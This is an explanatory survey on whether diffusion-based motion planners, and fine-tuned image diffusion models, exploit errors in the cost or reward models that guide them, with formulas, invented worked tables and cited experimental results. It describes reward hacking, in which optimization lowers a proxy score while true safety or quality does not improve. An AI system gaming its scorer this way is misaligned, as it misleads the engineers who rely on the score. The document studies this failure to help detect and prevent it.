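# Can generative planners exploit the cost models that guide them toward safe trajectories?

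## How diffusion planners are steered, and what counts as exploiting a cost model

A diffusion planner is a generative model that plans the motion of a robot, vehicle or simulated body. Like diffusion models that generate images, it starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps. The planner learns from recorded motion which movements are typical, but these aren't always safe, because the recordings may include collisions or a new obstacle may have appeared. Engineers therefore steer the planner while it generates, often with a cost model, which is a learned or hand-written function that scores how unsafe a trajectory is, with lower scores for safer ones. Cost models have errors, and steering is in effect a search for trajectories with low scores, so it may find trajectories that score well but are dangerous.

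### Trajectories, noise and the score

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, a planner that later studies commonly use as a baseline. Diffuser represents a trajectory as an array with one column per timestep. Each column holds the state (where the robot is and how fast it is moving) above the action (the command it carries out at that timestep). In Maze2D, a standard benchmark in which a ball rolls through a flat maze, a state takes four numbers and an action takes two. A plan of 384 steps, a usual length for the larger maze, is therefore an array of six rows and 384 columns, or 2,304 numbers. Diffuser generates all the columns at once because a plan toward a goal has to fit both the start and the goal.

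Almost any way of filling in those 2,304 numbers gives a nonsensical trajectory, in which the ball jumps about or passes through walls. *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (Yang, Lee and Han, 2026) describes the trajectories that obey the robot's physics as a small part of the space of all arrays, with the training trajectories lying near a still thinner region inside it, called the data manifold. The prior is the distribution of trajectories that the diffusion model learns from the data, before any steering.

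Training works by spoiling good trajectories and learning to repair them. In the standard recipe, which Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, set out step by step, the noisy version of a recorded trajectory x₀ after n steps is

xₙ = √aₙ · x₀ + √(1 − aₙ) · w,

where w is an array of Gaussian random numbers and aₙ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as n grows. Early on, xₙ is mostly trajectory; at the end it is practically all noise. A neural network takes xₙ and n as input and learns to predict the noise.

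Predicting the noise amounts to estimating the score, the gradient of the log density, which points in the direction that would make a noisy trajectory more probable fastest. This score is unrelated to the single number that a cost model returns. For a bell curve with mean 5 and variance 1, the score at 7 is −2, which points back toward the mean. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the score as showing how to nudge samples toward more likely regions. *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* (2026) states that the network's predicted noise is approximately −√(1 − aₙ) times the score.

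To generate a plan, the planner draws an array of pure noise and repeats the update

xₙ₋₁ = (xₙ + βₙ · score(xₙ)) / √(1 − βₙ) + √βₙ · z,

in which βₙ sets the step size and z is a little fresh noise. Yang and colleagues used 256 such steps for mazes and 20 for simulated walking and hopping.

The robot then carries out only the beginning of the plan. In Diffuser's control loop, the planner fixes the first column to the robot's current state and generates a plan, the robot carries out the first action, and the planner starts again from the robot's new state. Some planners let the robot go further before replanning. In *DiRecT* (Giaretta, Li and Azizan, 2026), a simulated agent pushed a T-shaped block by executing the first 8 steps of each 16-step plan, so a full episode of 360 steps used 45 plans. A collision late in a plan may therefore never happen. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive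 Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that later replanning cannot undo a collision in the opening steps.

### The tilted distribution

Steering has to make trajectories safer and keep them plausible. The usual way to write down that aim is a tilted distribution, the prior reweighted by cost:

p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ) · exp(−λ · C(τ)).

Here τ is a trajectory, p is the prior, C is the cost model, and λ is the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the cost model steers relative to the prior. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", with the constant chosen so that the probabilities add to one.

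Suppose a safe route has cost 0 and a risky one has cost 1. With λ = 3, tilting multiplies the odds in favor of the safe route by e³, or about 20. If the data contain the risky route 1,000 times as often as the safe one, the risky route is still about 50 times as common after tilting. With λ = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the safe route becomes about 22 times as common as the risky one. A trajectory with zero probability under the prior stays at zero whatever its cost.

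Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, use the same formula with a reward, which can be read as minus the cost. They note that the tilted distribution solves an optimization problem. In terms of cost, it minimizes λ times the average cost plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

This can go wrong in two ways. First, C is the cost model, not the true cost, so an error in it shifts the target distribution, and even a perfect sampler would sample from the wrong one. Second, even when C is right, it scores finished trajectories, while steering has to act on noisy ones. Exact steering would need, at every step, the average of exp(−λC) over all the finished trajectories the current noisy array could become. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this intractable in general and note that practitioners usually estimate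 it from a handful of samples. The robot planner in *Sum of Costs Diffusion with Dynamic Guidance for Motion Planning* (2026) applies its cost function to the network's current guess at the finished trajectory, and starts guidance only once enough noise has been removed for that guess to be worth evaluating.

Some planners have a stricter target. Chen and colleagues exclude every trajectory whose total cost exceeds a stated limit and sample from the rest according to the prior, reweighted by reward.

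Three main methods steer diffusion planners toward safe samples. Gradient guidance moves each denoising step along the gradient of a separate cost model or classifier. *Trajectory Generation, Control, and Safety with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Botteghi, Califano and colleagues, 2023) does this with a network that labels each timestep safe or unsafe. Classifier-free guidance steers by the difference between the diffusion model's own predictions with and without a condition, such as a cost limit, so it needs no separate safety model. Projection replaces a sample with the nearest point that satisfies a stated constraint. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (2026), a multi-agent planner, does this after every denoising update.

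Constraints of this kind often come from a barrier function, which is non-negative exactly on the safe set. Botteghi and colleagues limit how much its value can fall from one timestep to the next, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there. Their planner uses this limit to label training data for a classifier, so the sampler is guided only by a learned approximation of the rigorous safety condition.

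### Predicted, planned and executed cost

Whether steering has worked depends on which of three costs we consider. The predicted cost is the guiding model's score for the trajectory. The planned cost is the true cost the trajectory would have if the robot followed it exactly. The executed cost is the true cost of what the robot actually does, given real friction, walls and an imperfect controller.

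The numbers in the following table are invented. A delivery robot crosses a warehouse, and cost is the number of timesteps it spends in a forbidden zone. The planner's own check passes any plan with a predicted cost of 10 or less. Each row gives averages over 100 plans.

| Case | Predicted cost | Planned cost | Executed cost | Distinct routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30 | 30 | 31 | 8 |
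| Steering works | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Exploitation of a wrong cost model | 4 | 29 | 30 | 7 |
| Plan meets its constraint but cannot be executed | 5 | 5 | 27 | 7 |
| Guidance too weak | 29 | 30 | 31 | 8 |
| Loss of variety | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Only the case in the third row is exploitation in the strict sense, where steering lowers the cost model's score while the true cost stays the same, falls much less, or rises. Identifying it requires a comparison with unsteered plans, because a cost model that doesn't penalize some hazard will give low scores to a few unsafe plans even without steering. Those mistakes are ordinary prediction error, and exploitation occurs when steering pushes plans toward them.

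Chen and colleagues found evidence that such errors are common. On several tasks from DSRL, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning from recorded data, the cost classifiers' predictions had a low and unstable correlation with the true total cost. A planner could exploit these errors, but a weak correlation alone doesn't show that it does. Showing that requires comparing the true costs of steered and unsteered plans.

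Formal definitions of reward hacking, a related term from reinforcement learning, help to set the threshold for what counts as exploiting a cost model. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) counts a proxy reward as hackable if it ranks any policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another that the true reward ranks higher. Almost every realistic proxy is hackable by this definition. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead defines hacking relative to a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behavior, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does. In the paper's traffic example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do.

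Laidlaw and colleagues' definition carries over to planners fairly directly, with the prior as the base, but it is narrower than the definition here. In the exploitation row, steering lowers the planned cost only from 30 to 29. Because that is still an improvement, the case would not qualify under their definition. It qualifies here because the predicted cost fell from 30 to 4 while the planned cost barely changed, and anyone who relied on the prediction of 4 would send the robot through the forbidden zone.

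In the fourth row, the cost model is right and the plan meets its constraint, but the robot cannot follow the plan. Giaretta and colleagues measured this gap between planning and execution in a maze with added obstacles, sampling one plan per trial and tracking it with a standard feedback controller. With Projected Diffusion, all 100 plans avoided the obstacles, but the robot avoided them in 22 of the 100 runs. With one variant of SafeDiffuser, a planner that uses barrier functions, all 100 plans again avoided the obstacles, but the robot did so in 4 runs. Giaretta and colleagues attribute the gap to plans that strayed far from the training data, often straight through the maze walls.

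Both cases produce false-safe trajectories, which are unsafe but pass the planner's own check. They need different remedies, because a more accurate cost model would close the gap between 4 and 29 in the table but would not change the gap between 5 and 27.

Weak guidance is easier to spot, since the planner's check rejects most of the plans, but it can make an experiment hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues tested classifier guidance in a maze with one circular unsafe region of radius 1. Unguided plans went 0.924 deep into the region and guided plans 0.922. Over 100 runs, the outcomes were the same with and without guidance: 52 successes, 26 wall collisions, 21 entries into the unsafe region and one timeout. A result like this is poor evidence for or against exploitation, because the guidance barely changed the plans.

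Sometimes a larger guidance scale is enough to steer the samples. In image generation, *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) reports that classifier gradients had to be multiplied by a constant above 1, after which the classifier's probabilities for the intended classes rose to nearly 100%. These probabilities are the guiding classifier's own output, so they correspond to a planner's predicted cost. In other cases no scale helps. Dandapanthula and Boffi analyze a reward that drops by a fixed amount at a boundary and is flat everywhere else. Its gradient is zero on both sides, so gradient guidance leaves the samples unchanged. A collision cost of 1 inside an obstacle and 0 outside has this shape. *PC-Diffuser* (2026), a paper on driving, makes the related claim that hand-crafted reward classifiers often lack meaningful gradients.

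Loss of variety leaves all three costs low. The plans are safe but identical, so a robot whose one route is blocked has no alternative. Some narrowing is built into the target distribution. Under Dandapanthula and Boffi's formulas, for a bell-shaped prior with a quadratic reward, the exact tilted distribution has a third of the prior's variance when λ times the prior's variance equals 1. Samplers can narrow it further. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) shows analytically, for a similar case, that a greedy form of guidance gains more expected reward than exact tilting but loses more variance. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) tests image models for over-optimization and lost diversity separately, using measures of prompt alignment and human preference for the first and a perceptual distance between images for the second.

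Researchers use "reward hacking" inconsistently. Dandapanthula and Boffi use it to mean over-optimizing the reward at the expense of fidelity to the learned distribution, which can happen even when the reward function is exactly right. Reported reward hacking in a diffusion model may therefore be a loss of variety or realism in the samples, with no error in the cost model.

### Four views and three disputed points

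Researchers disagree about whether steering produces false-safe plans. Janner and colleagues built Diffuser on the idea that planning by sampling from a learned prior avoids the adversarial examples that conventional optimizers find in learned models. Others blame gradient guidance for such plans, and *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) describes it as prone to reward hacking. Chen and colleagues avoid cost gradients and condition the planner on a cost limit. *Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* (Kim, Majd and colleagues, 2025) enforces safety on every sample during denoising and calls the resulting trajectories safe "by construction". The disagreement is over whether the error arises in the cost model or in the sampling step, whether a plan that passes its check is safe when a robot executes it, and whether a cost model can be made hard to exploit.

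## The case that the learned prior prevents exploitation

Before diffusion planners, planning with a learned model usually had two separate parts. A dynamics model was trained on recorded motion to predict the next state from the current state and an action. An optimizer then searched for the sequence of actions with the best predicted outcome. Janner and colleagues argue that this combination rarely works as described, because a powerful optimizer exploits the model's errors.

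Suppose a dynamics model wrongly predicts that a robot can slide through the corner of a wall. Few recorded trajectories come near that corner, so the error barely affects the model's average accuracy. But an optimizer compares many action sequences, and the shortcut through the wall looks better than any real route. Janner and colleagues liken such plans to adversarial examples, which are inputs tuned to make a neural network give a wrong answer. They add that researchers had mostly coped by using weaker optimizers, such as random shooting, which tries random action sequences and keeps the best one. They proposed instead to drop the separate optimizer and make planning nearly the same as sampling from a model of real trajectories.

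### How Diffuser plans by sampling

Diffuser is designed to sample from a distribution proportional to p(τ) · h(τ), where p is the prior and h measures how well a trajectory suits the task. If h is exp(−λC), this is the tilted distribution. If the task is to reach a goal, h rules out every trajectory that misses it, and Diffuser enforces this by overwriting the goal's entries in the array during denoising. Because h multiplies p, a trajectory needs a reasonable value of both to be a likely sample. The slide through the wall may suit the task very well, but if nothing in the recordings resembles it, its prior probability is close to zero.

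To pursue a reward, Diffuser uses a second network, J, that predicts a trajectory's total reward. At each denoising step, the diffusion model proposes a mean μ for the next, less noisy trajectory. Diffuser shifts that mean to

μ + α · Σ · ∇J(μ),

where α is the guidance scale and Σ is the variance of the noise at that step. It then draws a sample around the shifted mean. Since Σ shrinks as denoising goes on, J moves the plan most in the early steps, and the last steps follow the prior almost alone.

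Janner and colleagues wrote about errors in dynamics models, but their argument extends to the cost models that steer planners toward safety, because they trained the predictor J on the same trajectories as the diffusion model. A predictor trained this way should be most accurate near its training data, and the prior keeps samples there.

"Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis" reports its most relevant experiment on this question with Diffuser's network as a dynamics model inside MPPI, a conventional optimizer that tries many perturbed action sequences and averages them according to predicted reward. On simulated running and hopping tasks, this combination did no better than random actions, while Diffuser itself averaged 77.5 on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. The paper attributes Diffuser's success to joining the model to the planner, not to more accurate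 predictions. The result is consistent with MPPI exploiting errors in the learned model. But the paper does not report the predicted reward of the failed plans, and a network built to generate whole trajectories may just be a poor step-by-step simulator.

Their maze results are weaker evidence than they look. In the mazes, Diffuser averaged 119.5 and MPPI 16.2, but MPPI used the true dynamics, which contain no errors to exploit. Janner and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of planning over long horizons.

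Later work confirms that the prior pulls plans toward familiar motion. In *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner*, Jeon, Min and Park (2025) tested planners on picking up gold that lay off the shortest route through a maze. They found that diffusion planners favor trajectories like those in the training data, and that gradient guidance often finds only the best of those. Jeon and colleagues consider this a defect because it keeps the planner from discovering new solutions. But it could also help prevent exploitation, since plans that exploit a cost model may be unfamiliar too.

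The prior differs from the data, though. When Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser only on straight-line trajectories, it also generated V-shaped ones by joining two lines where they crossed. This ability to recombine pieces of motion is one of Diffuser's advantages, but it also means that the prior gives non-negligible probability to trajectories nobody recorded, and a cost model trained on the same recordings had no examples of them to learn from.

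### The ratio that exact sampling preserves

The strongest version of the argument doesn't depend on how Diffuser works. It starts from the fact that the tilted distribution minimizes λ times the average cost plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, state the equivalent result for rewards and prove that the solution is unique. The proof is short. For any distribution q over trajectories,

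λ · E_q[C] + KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p̃) − log Z,

where E_q[C] is the average cost under q, and Z is the average of exp(−λC) under the prior. Z doesn't depend on q, and KL(q‖p̃) is zero only when q equals p̃, so p̃ is the only minimizer.

Exact steering therefore lowers the predicted cost but incurs a penalty for every departure from the prior. If a planner draws all its plans from a set of trajectories with prior probability m, its divergence from the prior is at least log(1/m). This minimum is 2.3 for a set that makes up a tenth of the prior and 13.8 for one that makes up a millionth.

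Now compare two sets. Let S be the truly safe trajectories and F the false-safe ones, and suppose the cost model gives every trajectory in both sets the same score c. Tilting multiplies the probability of each set by the same factor, exp(−λc), which cancels in the ratio:

p̃(F) / p̃(S) = p(F) / p(S).

The guidance scale λ has dropped out, so if the prior contains one false-safe trajectory for every 100,000 truly safe ones, the tilted distribution does too, whether λ is 1 or 1,000. If the cost model misses a hazard, stronger guidance therefore doesn't make false-safe trajectories more common relative to truly safe ones. A conventional optimizer offers no such guarantee, because it may return either of two trajectories with equal scores. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) derives the same property for reinforcement learning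 with a KL penalty, where two samples with equal rewards keep their original odds at any penalty strength.

An experiment with language models suggests that a learned prior can make high-scoring oddities too improbable for ordinary amounts of steering to reach. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used an optimizer to find token sequences that a reward model scored highly. A chat model would produce the highest-scoring one with a probability of about e^−1340. They calculated that if a model produced that sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved normally, the divergence would be 13.35 and the average reward would rise by less than 0.03. In the notation used here, λ would have to exceed about 500 before the gain in reward outweighed the divergence.

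This protection comes from measuring departure from the prior by KL divergence, which depends on how improbable a trajectory is. Moitra and colleagues compare it with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far each sample has to move. Under a Wasserstein penalty, the best strategy is to take a sample from the prior and move it to a nearby point with a higher reward, even if the prior gives that point zero probability. If a safe plan passes close to an error in the cost model, this strategy could move the plan into the error.

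### How a small scoring error grows

The equal-score case is the best one for the prior. Suppose instead that false-safe trajectories score lower than truly safe ones by an amount D. The factors no longer cancel, and

p̃(F) / p̃(S) = [p(F) / p(S)] · exp(λD).

The ratio now grows exponentially with the guidance scale. GX-Chen and colleagues describe the same effect in reinforcement learning, where linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability.

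Suppose, for example, that false-safe trajectories have a prior probability of 0.000001 and truly safe ones 0.1. The remaining 90% or so are openly unsafe, meaning the cost model correctly gives them a high score. If the predicted costs are 0 for false-safe trajectories, 0.5 for truly safe ones and 1.5 for openly unsafe ones, then D is 0.5, and exact sampling gives the following mix of plans.

| Guidance scale | Truly safe | False-safe | Openly unsafe | Average predicted cost |
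|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.0001% | 90% | 1.40 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.01% | 5.7% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.15% | 0.04% | 0.50 |
| 20 | 82% | 18% | below 0.01% | 0.41 |
| 30 | 3% | 97% | below 0.01% | 0.01 |

Up to a scale of about 10, steering works as intended, and only about one plan in 500 is unsafe. Beyond that, the predicted cost keeps falling while the plans become more dangerous. At a scale of 30, nearly every plan is false-safe, even though the sampler is perfect and only one in a million trajectories was false-safe before steering. Someone who looked only at the predicted cost would think 30 was the best setting.

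False-safe plans overtake truly safe ones at the scale

λ = log[p(S) / p(F)] / D,

which here is 11.5 / 0.5, or 23. The formula shows how limited the prior's protection is, since rarity enters only through a logarithm. Making the false-safe trajectories ten times rarer raises the threshold from 23 to about 28. Halving the scoring error raises it to 46. A more accurate cost model therefore helps far more than a cleaner dataset.

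Whether a scale of 23 is high or low depends on D, because only the product λD matters. If the cost counts timesteps in a forbidden zone and the model underestimates the cost of some trajectories by 5 timesteps, the threshold with the same prior probabilities is 2.3. Jeon and colleagues found that the best guidance strength varied from task to task even within a single maze, so engineers have no standard safe value to use.

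Whether the prior prevents exploitation also depends on how the cost model's errors are distributed. Kwa and colleagues studied rewards made up of a true value plus an error. If the errors are heavy-tailed (extreme values are not especially rare), a policy can reach any average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the prior and being no more useful than it. The policy does this by making an error of size t happen about 1/t of the time. As t grows, the gain in average reward stays roughly constant, while the divergence from the prior shrinks toward zero. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, relaxing the penalty on divergence improves the true value. Kwa and colleagues found that the language reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but they doubt that errors are independent in practice.

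They also note that a bounded reward rules out this extreme failure. Many cost models have such a bound, because a count of collisions or a probability of danger can't fall below zero. D then can't exceed the score of the truly safe trajectories. If those score 0.02, the ratio can grow by at most a factor of e^0.6, or about 1.8, even at a scale of 30. In the worked example, the damage was possible because truly safe trajectories scored 0.5, which left room for other trajectories to score lower.

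### When safe behavior is rare in the data

Safe behavior made up a tenth of the prior in the example above, but it may be much rarer, for instance if the recordings come from careless drivers or if a new obstacle blocks the usual route. If its prior probability drops from 0.1 to 0.0001 and nothing else changes, truly safe, false-safe and openly unsafe plans are equally common at a scale of 9.2. Openly unsafe plans become more common at lower scales, and false-safe plans at higher ones. Even at the best scale, about 9.7, only 35% of the plans are truly safe, compared with 99.8% at nearly the same scale with the original data.

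The prior therefore offers the least protection when the planner needs the most steering. Jeon and colleagues saw this need for stronger steering in their maze, where the right guidance strength depended on how far the gold lay from the planner's unguided route.

If the cost model gives false-safe and truly safe trajectories the same scores, and the false-safe ones are ten times as common in the prior, ten out of every eleven plans that pass the check will be false-safe at any scale. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on training language models, similarly argues that a model can collapse onto "shortcut" behaviors while incurring little KL penalty if the reference model already produces them. GX-Chen and colleagues propose to correct such imbalances by raising the reward of good samples that the reference model rarely produces. A planner could use this method only with some way to identify which low-cost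 trajectories were truly safe, and a cost model that scores both kinds the same can't provide that information.

All these figures assume exact sampling, which real planners only approximate, so they add errors of their own.

### Penalties for leaving the prior in image models

The best experimental evidence on whether staying close to the prior prevents exploitation comes from image generation. Most of it concerns fine-tuning, in which researchers use reinforcement learning to adjust a model's weights so that its images score higher. They often add a KL penalty for departing from the original model. According to the tutorial *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025), fine-tuning with this penalty has the same objective as guidance during sampling, and therefore the same target distribution.

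In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the clearest result in favor of the penalty. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator closely related to diffusion models, on GenEval. This benchmark uses object detectors to check whether an image contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95% with or without the penalty. They then scored images from both versions with models not used in training. On DeQA, which rates image quality, the original model scored 4.07, the version with the penalty 4.01 and the version without it 2.77. On ImageReward, which predicts human preferences, the scores were 0.87, 1.03 and 0.44, in the same order.

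The two versions had earned the same reward, which supports Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty is not equivalent to stopping training early. It does require longer training, however, and some prompts still led to reward hacking. More selective penalties have also worked. *GARDO* (2025) reports that penalizing only the roughly 10% of samples with the most uncertain rewards was enough to prevent reward hacking. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), a penalty that adapts during training reduced the number of images with blank white backgrounds while rewards stayed high.

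*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, May 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its experiments, models fine-tuned on checkable rewards such as GenEval learned to leave out backgrounds and repeat the same structures. A KL penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but at similar rewards, images from runs with and without the penalty looked similarly hacked. Adding a second reward for human preference delayed the problem and made it milder, but the shortcuts could still take over with enough training.

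Liu and colleagues have the stronger evidence because they measured the difference, while Liang and colleagues only described theirs. Both results may still be right, because the two training setups differed. Liang and colleagues switched off classifier-free guidance, so their Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium started at 20% on GenEval instead of 63% and had to move much further from its prior to reach a high score. Liu and colleagues also tuned their penalty to keep the divergence small throughout training.

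The worked example suggests another reason results could differ. Truly safe plans had a predicted cost of 0.5. If a planner's average predicted cost is 0.41, at least 18% of its plans must be false-safe, however it was steered, because no mix of the other plans could average that low. Likewise, any model that gets a higher reward than good images can get must be hacking the reward, with or without a penalty. A penalty can make a difference only when the same score can be reached both with and without hacking. Even then, it favors whichever way is closer to the prior, which may be hacking.

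Comparing models at equal reward is therefore a better test than comparing them after equal training. *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, August 2026) makes the equal-reward comparison for seven fine-tuning methods. It uses each method to train a model until its images score about 6.0 on a learned measure of aesthetic quality, up from 5.5 for the original model, and then compares the results on 12 other measures. The same gain in the trained reward came with very different amounts of damage. On ImageReward, the original model scored 0.92, and the fine-tuned models ranged from 0.68 to 1.00. On Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of images is from a reference set (lower is better), the fine-tuned models ranged from 49 to 101.

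The comparison includes DPOK, which has a KL penalty, and DDPO, an earlier method without one. DPOK did better on Fréchet Inception Distance (63 against 95) and kept more variety among its images, but did worse on ImageReward (0.79 against 0.90). The methods differ in other ways too, but the result gives little support to the idea that a penalty protects every aspect of quality.

Yan and colleagues' own method performed best overall. It applies the aesthetic reward only in the middle of denoising, and in the last stage it rewards the model for staying close to what the original model would have produced. In a separate test with a different trained reward, the full method raised the match between image and prompt from 0.239 to 0.244. Without the last stage, the match reached only 0.241, so the reward for staying close to the prior accounts for more than half of the gain on that measure. Image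 quality still declined somewhat when Yan and colleagues pushed the aesthetic score much higher.

Held-out scorers can miss the same flaws as the trained scorer. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore, a model of human preferences, leaving out the penalty hardly changed the DeQA score (4.16 without it, 4.22 with it). Yet the version without the penalty had collapsed into a single style and produced nearly identical images from different random starting points. Liu and colleagues suspect that their quality measures overlapped too much with PickScore to detect the problem.

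### From fine-tuned image models to guided planners

These results are limited evidence about guided planners because fine-tuning works differently from guidance. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights over hundreds of updates, and the penalty appears explicitly in the training objective. Guidance leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the plan at each denoising step, and the planner never computes how far its plans have departed from the prior. With a reward like GenEval, fine-tuning can reinforce a hacked image only after the model generates one, so it may miss a shortcut that the prior almost never produces. Gradient guidance can follow the slope of the cost model toward such an error even if the planner has never sampled it.

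Liang and colleagues come closest to connecting the two. During fine-tuning, they trained a critic, a network that predicts the final reward from a partly denoised image, and afterwards used its gradient to guide sampling. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, a single guided image earned a higher reward than the best of several unguided ones. But they measured this with the reward the critic had learned to predict, so the gain could be real improvement, exploitation or both.

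The ratio formula does carry over, because it describes the target that both methods share. The practice of comparing methods at equal reward also carries over, and it suits planners better than image models because a simulator can count collisions without relying on another learned scorer, while image quality has no exact measure. Researchers could tune several planners until their plans had the same predicted cost, then compare the collisions. If that predicted cost were lower than any truly safe trajectory can score, the formula implies that every planner would produce false-safe plans, however closely it followed its prior.

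## The case that gradient guidance attacks the cost model

The ratio formula assumes exact sampling from the tilted distribution, which gradient guidance only approximates. Critics argue that gradient guidance finds errors in a cost model the same way adversarial attacks find errors in neural networks, by following gradients.

### The guidance update

For exact steering, the planner would have to add to the prior's score at each noisy trajectory xₙ the term

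∇ log E[exp(−λC(x₀)) | xₙ],

where E[… | xₙ] is the usually intractable average over finished trajectories x₀. Planners replace this term with one of two approximations.

Classifier guidance relies on a network that can read noisy trajectories. Engineers take recorded trajectories with known costs, add random amounts of noise, and train a network Cₙ to predict the original cost from the noisy version. Backpropagation through this network gives the gradient, which shows how the predicted cost would change with each number in the array. The update is then essentially Diffuser's, with a cost in place of a reward:

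xₙ₋₁ = μ − λ · σₙ² · ∇Cₙ(xₙ) + σₙ · z,

where μ is the diffusion model's proposed mean, σₙ² is the variance of the noise at that step and z is fresh noise. If the network is a classifier that outputs the probability of "safe", the gradient of that probability's logarithm takes the place of −∇Cₙ.

Training-free guidance uses a cost model that works only on clean samples, such as an off-the-shelf image classifier or a hand-written collision cost. The planner first makes a one-step estimate of the clean trajectory,

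x̂₀ = (xₙ − √(1 − aₙ) · ε(xₙ, n)) / √aₙ,

where ε is the noise that the diffusion network predicts. It then scores x̂₀ and backpropagates through both the cost model and the diffusion network to find the gradient with respect to xₙ. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) gives the resulting step as

xₙ₋₁ = μ − ηₙ · ∇C(x̂₀(xₙ)) + σₙ · z,

with a step size ηₙ. Lai and colleagues treat classifier guidance as a special case of this approach in which the guiding function is a learned classifier.

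The estimate x̂₀ is an average over possible clean trajectories. If a robot could pass a pillar on either side, the average may run through the pillar, and the cost model would score a collision that no finished plan contains. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work proving that training-free guidance doesn't approximate the exact guidance term. The paper instead analyzes this guidance as an optimizer and shows that, under certain smoothness conditions, it reliably reduces the guiding model's loss late in denoising. That result concerns only the loss, so it holds whether or not the sample itself improves.

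### What guidance shares with an adversarial attack

A typical attack on an image classifier starts from a photo the classifier labels correctly. The attacker computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels, moves each pixel slightly in the direction that favors a wrong label, and repeats this while keeping the total change too small for people to notice. The classifier's weights stay fixed. Gradient guidance does the same calculation, and Shen and colleagues describe attacks as "akin to" guidance.

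Adversarial attacks and guidance differ in what happens around the gradient step. An attack starts from a finished image and limits how far it can move, while guidance starts from noise and has no such limit, though the diffusion model pulls the sample back toward the data between gradient steps. The attacker wants the classifier to be wrong and the engineer wants the plan to be safe, but the engineer's goal doesn't change the gradient, which lowers the predicted cost whether or not the true cost falls.

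*NatADiff* (2025), which deliberately steers diffusion models toward adversarial images, concludes that this adversarial guidance works by the same mechanisms as ordinary classifier guidance. *DocVCE* (2025), which studies document images, states that direct classifier guidance generally produces adversarial examples. Its method compares the classifier's gradient in each patch with one derived from the diffusion model's conditional predictions, and discards the patches where the two point in very different directions.

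### The question Ho and Salimans raised

Researchers judged guided images mainly by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and the Inception score, which both rely on an image classifier. The Inception score, for instance, is high when the classifier assigns each image confidently to one class and the images together cover many classes. Soon after classifier guidance was introduced, Ho and Salimans (2022) asked in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* whether it improves these measures simply because it is adversarial against such classifiers. They developed classifier-free guidance partly to answer this question.

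They trained diffusion models on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photos, and generated 50,000 images at each guidance strength. At 128 by 128 pixels and 256 sampling steps, a strength of 0.3 improved FID from 7.27 to 2.43, better than the 2.97 reported for a classifier-guided model. A strength of 4 raised the Inception score from 82 to 421, but FID worsened to 21.5 as the images became less varied.

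The experiment used no classifier gradient, so it shows that guidance can improve both measures without a gradient attack on a classifier. Classifier guidance may still improve them through such an attack, since two methods can reach similar scores in different ways and Ho and Salimans didn't test classifier-guided images for adversarial patterns.

### Low loss with the wrong image

Shen and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained only on clean photos, to steer an ImageNet diffusion model toward the class "indigo bird". They plotted the classifier's loss at every denoising step and, for comparison, measured its loss on 100 real photos of the class. The guidance worked in one run and failed in another, but the loss still reached a low level in the failed run. That run is the image equivalent of a false-safe trajectory, though one example isn't enough to tell how often this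 happens.

They then removed the diffusion model to see what the classifier gradients would produce on their own. They started from a random background and took 1,000 gradient steps toward "cock" or "goldfinch". The ordinary ResNet-50 produced nothing recognizable. A classifier trained on noisy images produced pictures that resembled the birds, and one trained to resist adversarial attacks produced more vivid ones. The ordinary classifier's gradient had lowered its loss mainly by adding patterns that are meaningless to people.

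Shen and colleagues explain the difference with a proposition about noise. Suppose a loss never exceeds C in size, but may change arbitrarily fast. If we average it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the slope of the averaged loss is at most

C · √(2 / (πσ²)),

or about 0.8C/σ. Averaging flattens any ripple much narrower than the noise, and a network trained on noisy samples learns something close to this average. With C = 1, the limit on the slope is 0.8 when σ is 1 but 80 when σ is 0.01, so the protection fades as denoising nears its end. A trained network also only approximates the average, and Shen and colleagues expect classifiers trained on noisy samples to remain exposed to adversarial gradients.

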